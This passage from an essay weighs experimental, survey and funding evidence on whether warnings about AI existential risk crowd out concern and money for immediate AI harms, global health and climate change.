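Each study had four groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, each with a short introduction. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

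Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on one or more of these measures:

- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the outcome, or be capable of causing it
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is in the next ten years
- **Impact:** how significant it would be if it happened.

Study 1 used only the first measure. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this measure might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about each separately in Study 2 and used all three measures in Study 3.

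The table shows how reading headlines about existential risk changed people's average ratings. The last column gives the adjusted p-value, which is roughly the chance of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the adjusted p-value is below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
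|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
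| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines increased people's worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They didn't significantly reduce concern about immediate harm in any of the studies, and in Study 1 they increased it. In Study 3, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, whichever headlines they had read.

One result fits the critics' claim. In Study 2, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference didn't reappear in Study 3, which is better evidence because it had more participants and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random from each category.

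A result that isn't significant can hide a real effect if the study is too small to detect it. This is a limited problem in Study 3, because the margin of error on the ten-point scales, calculated from the unadjusted p-values, is less than 0.3 points either way. A real fall of more than about 0.2 points in concern about immediate harm is therefore unlikely on any of the three measures.

### What the experiments leave open

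The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the experiments that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Her caution is right, because the participants never had to choose between dangers. They could rate every one ten out of ten, while a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry has to pick. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in institutions, which decide what to fund, regulate and put on the agenda. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't study journalists, companies, or the effects of reading such headlines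 every week for years.

The experiments also provide little evidence about climate change, since they compare one set of worries about AI with another. Hoes and Gilardi list the importance of other societal issues among the outcomes they measured, but report no result for it in the main text of their article. The headlines warned of catastrophe, so the experiments didn't test the argument that trillions of future people outweigh those alive now, or Schmidt's hope that AI will solve climate change.

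A survey gives some indirect evidence on whether warnings about AI distract people from climate change. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. This was two years after warnings of extinction first made headlines. Climate change might have ranked higher without those warnings, but AI had clearly not replaced it. In a separate test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme. It was poorly suited to mobilising the public, and presumably to distracting it as well.

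### When concern is limited

Most people don't use expected value to weigh future lives against present ones. If they did, and had to choose between saving one person today for certain and having some chance of saving ten people in a later generation, they would take any chance above 10%. In six studies with 5,095 Americans, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) found that people valued future lives less the more uncertain the rescue was and the further away the generation. As uncertainty grew, they increasingly preferred to save fewer people now.

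Empathy follows a similar pattern. Across four experiments with 4,698 people, *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* found that participants felt less empathy for someone suffering in the future than for someone suffering now, even when they expected the pain to be the same. They also gave less to a charity that helps people in the future than to one of the same type that helps people today. Longtermists are therefore arguing against a strong preference for the present, which reading a few headlines is unlikely to reverse.

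Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) tested whether encouraging people to think about later generations reduces their concern for people alive now. Over 8,700 people took part, according to an article in The Akron Legal News, apparently written by the researchers themselves. Some participants imagined sitting on a government committee that protects future generations and wrote a speech about its aims. Exercises like this increased concern for future people. When participants had only a fixed amount of concern to share out, they took the extra from members of their own group.

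This is the best experimental support for the critics, and it fits with what Hoes and Gilardi found. People can worry about something new without worrying less about other things, but when they have a fixed amount to divide, giving more to one cause leaves less for the others. Budgets are much more like the second case. Still, dividing points in a survey isn't the same as dividing money, and the people who received less were those the participants felt closest to, who are seldom the ones most in need of help.

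People who already hold longtermist views don't seem to care less about the present. *Caring for present and future generations alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reports five new studies and a reanalysis of an earlier one, with 4,032 people in all. Longtermists valued present generations, people outside their own group and nature more than the general population did. This doesn't show that longtermism makes anyone kinder, because generous people may be more drawn to it, or longtermists may be more inclined to give high ratings to everything.

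Concern about the future seems to help climate policy more than it distracts from it. A nationwide Swedish study, *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, found that how much people value the wellbeing of future generations plays a critical role in their views on costly climate measures. But the future generations in such studies are usually much closer than the ones longtermists have in mind. In a 2026 survey described in Good Good Good's *New study*, Americans said how many of the next 50 generations deserve moral concern. Fifty generations of 25 years span 1,250 years, which would include 125 billion people at ten billion per century. Someone who said all 50 generations deserve concern could still be indifferent to the trillions who might live after them.

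### What happened after the 2023 warnings

Events in the spring of 2023 provide a rough test outside the laboratory. Within about ten weeks, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

There is little sign that this crowded out concern about present harms. People searched Google for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" more often afterwards than in the months before. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as larger dangers. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three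 years, about four times as much per year.

The British government's AI Safety Summit that November, however, suggests that distant risks can distract from present ones. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle other risks.

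None of this can show what would have happened without the warnings. All kinds of interest in AI were growing after the release of ChatGPT, and concern about present harms might otherwise have grown even faster. But the critics predicted that groups working on present harms would lose attention and funding, and in that first year those groups mostly gained both.

### Which sums could crowd out another

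The amounts of money differ enormously. The Climate Policy Initiative (2026), a research organisation, estimates that public and private investment in climate projects worldwide totalled $2.1 trillion in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what four technology companies expect to spend on buildings and equipment, mostly for AI. Public climate aid is much smaller. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) tracks what rich countries have promised to poorer ones.

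Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main donors to AI safety. Their expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.9 billion, of which $1 billion comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder associated with effective altruism. This total is probably a little high, because some donors pass money to each other and Coefficient's figure also covers other catastrophic risks. It excludes safety spending by governments and AI companies.

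| | Amount per year | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Climate investment worldwide | $2.1 trillion (2025) | Growth slowed from 6% to 2–3% |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion (2026) | Third quarter up 84% on a year earlier |
| Rich countries' public climate pledges | $11.7 billion (from 2026) | Down from about $40 billion |
| AI safety philanthropy | $1.9 billion (2026) | Up from about $0.6 billion |

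Climate investment is over 1,000 times as large as AI safety philanthropy, so it would rise by less than 0.1% if every donor on Manifund's list switched to climate change. The world would still be about $4 trillion a year short of the $6.2 trillion that the Climate Policy Initiative says it needs by 2035.

The fall in public pledges is the clearest case of neglect in the table, and it has little to do with AI. Most of the old pledges expired in 2025. Since then, the United States has withdrawn from international climate efforts, many European governments have cut their aid budgets, and Germany, France and Japan have not yet said what they will give. Experts told Gabbatiss that wars, tight public finances and the rise of the far right were making new pledges harder. Some countries may still announce theirs, so the final fall could be smaller than 70%. Redirecting all AI safety philanthropy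 worldwide would replace only about a fifteenth of the missing money.

AI capital spending is about a third the size of all climate investment, so it could compete with clean energy for loans, transformers, electricians and grid connections. So far there is no clear sign that it has reduced climate investment. Private climate investment grew by 19% a year between 2019 and 2024, while technology companies were also spending more. A good part of it comes from people who weren't choosing between climate and AI, such as the households that spent $332 billion in 2024 on things like electric cars and heat pumps. The Climate Policy Initiative suggests that the recent slowdown in climate investment may partly reflect maturing markets and cheaper technology.

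But those figures may be too old to show the problem. By Fitzgerald's numbers, the four companies will spend nearly three times as much in 2026 as they did in 2024. If data centres are taking equipment and workers that wind farms need, the effect should be much easier to see in next year's climate figures.

Even then, longtermism isn't to blame for most of it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment made people worry about existential risk. This seems right to me, and it is simpler than some critics' explanation that talk of existential risk attracts investors by making AI sound powerful. Companies build data centres because they expect customers to pay for what the computers do, even if Altman writes about space colonies. They would have the same reason to build them if humanity had only a century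 left.

### Where longtermist money does compete

Longtermist donors could more plausibly crowd out other causes within effective altruism, where the same few funders pay for both AI safety and global health. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco (2025) first found that AI seemed to be taking money from global health, but withdrew that conclusion after adding missing data. GiveWell, which directs money to charities such as those that distribute bednets, had kept its funding steady, though that funding hadn't grown as fast as the total. A reader found that from 2022 to 2024, grants for global health fell by 9% and grants for long-term risks fell by 13%.

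Some of the new money for AI might otherwise have gone to health, so steady funding doesn't prove that nothing was lost. Coefficient Giving and its main funder also support health through their investments in some AI and biosecurity companies, because by default they donate their shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to Manifund, the foundation says Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

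People may be shifting between causes more than money is. The career advisers at 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to put their new effort into AI, so a graduate who asks them how to do good is now less likely to hear about malaria. A few hundred talented people could make a real difference to a small field such as pandemic preparedness, but grant data would not show their absence.

The small size of AI safety philanthropy doesn't prove that it is harmless, because a think tank with a budget of $5 million might persuade a government to move $5 billion. If longtermist arguments had led governments to cut climate aid, we would expect ministers or their advisers to mention AI or the far future when they explained the cuts. But the explanations Gabbatiss collected are about war, debt and domestic politics.

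This could change if the philanthropy becomes much larger. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a further $40 billion a year, about what rich countries used to pledge for climate aid, could depend on two AI companies selling shares to the public. The money would be new, not taken from a climate budget, but people who grew rich from AI would be choosing between AI safety, bednets and the climate on a scale that until now only governments have had.
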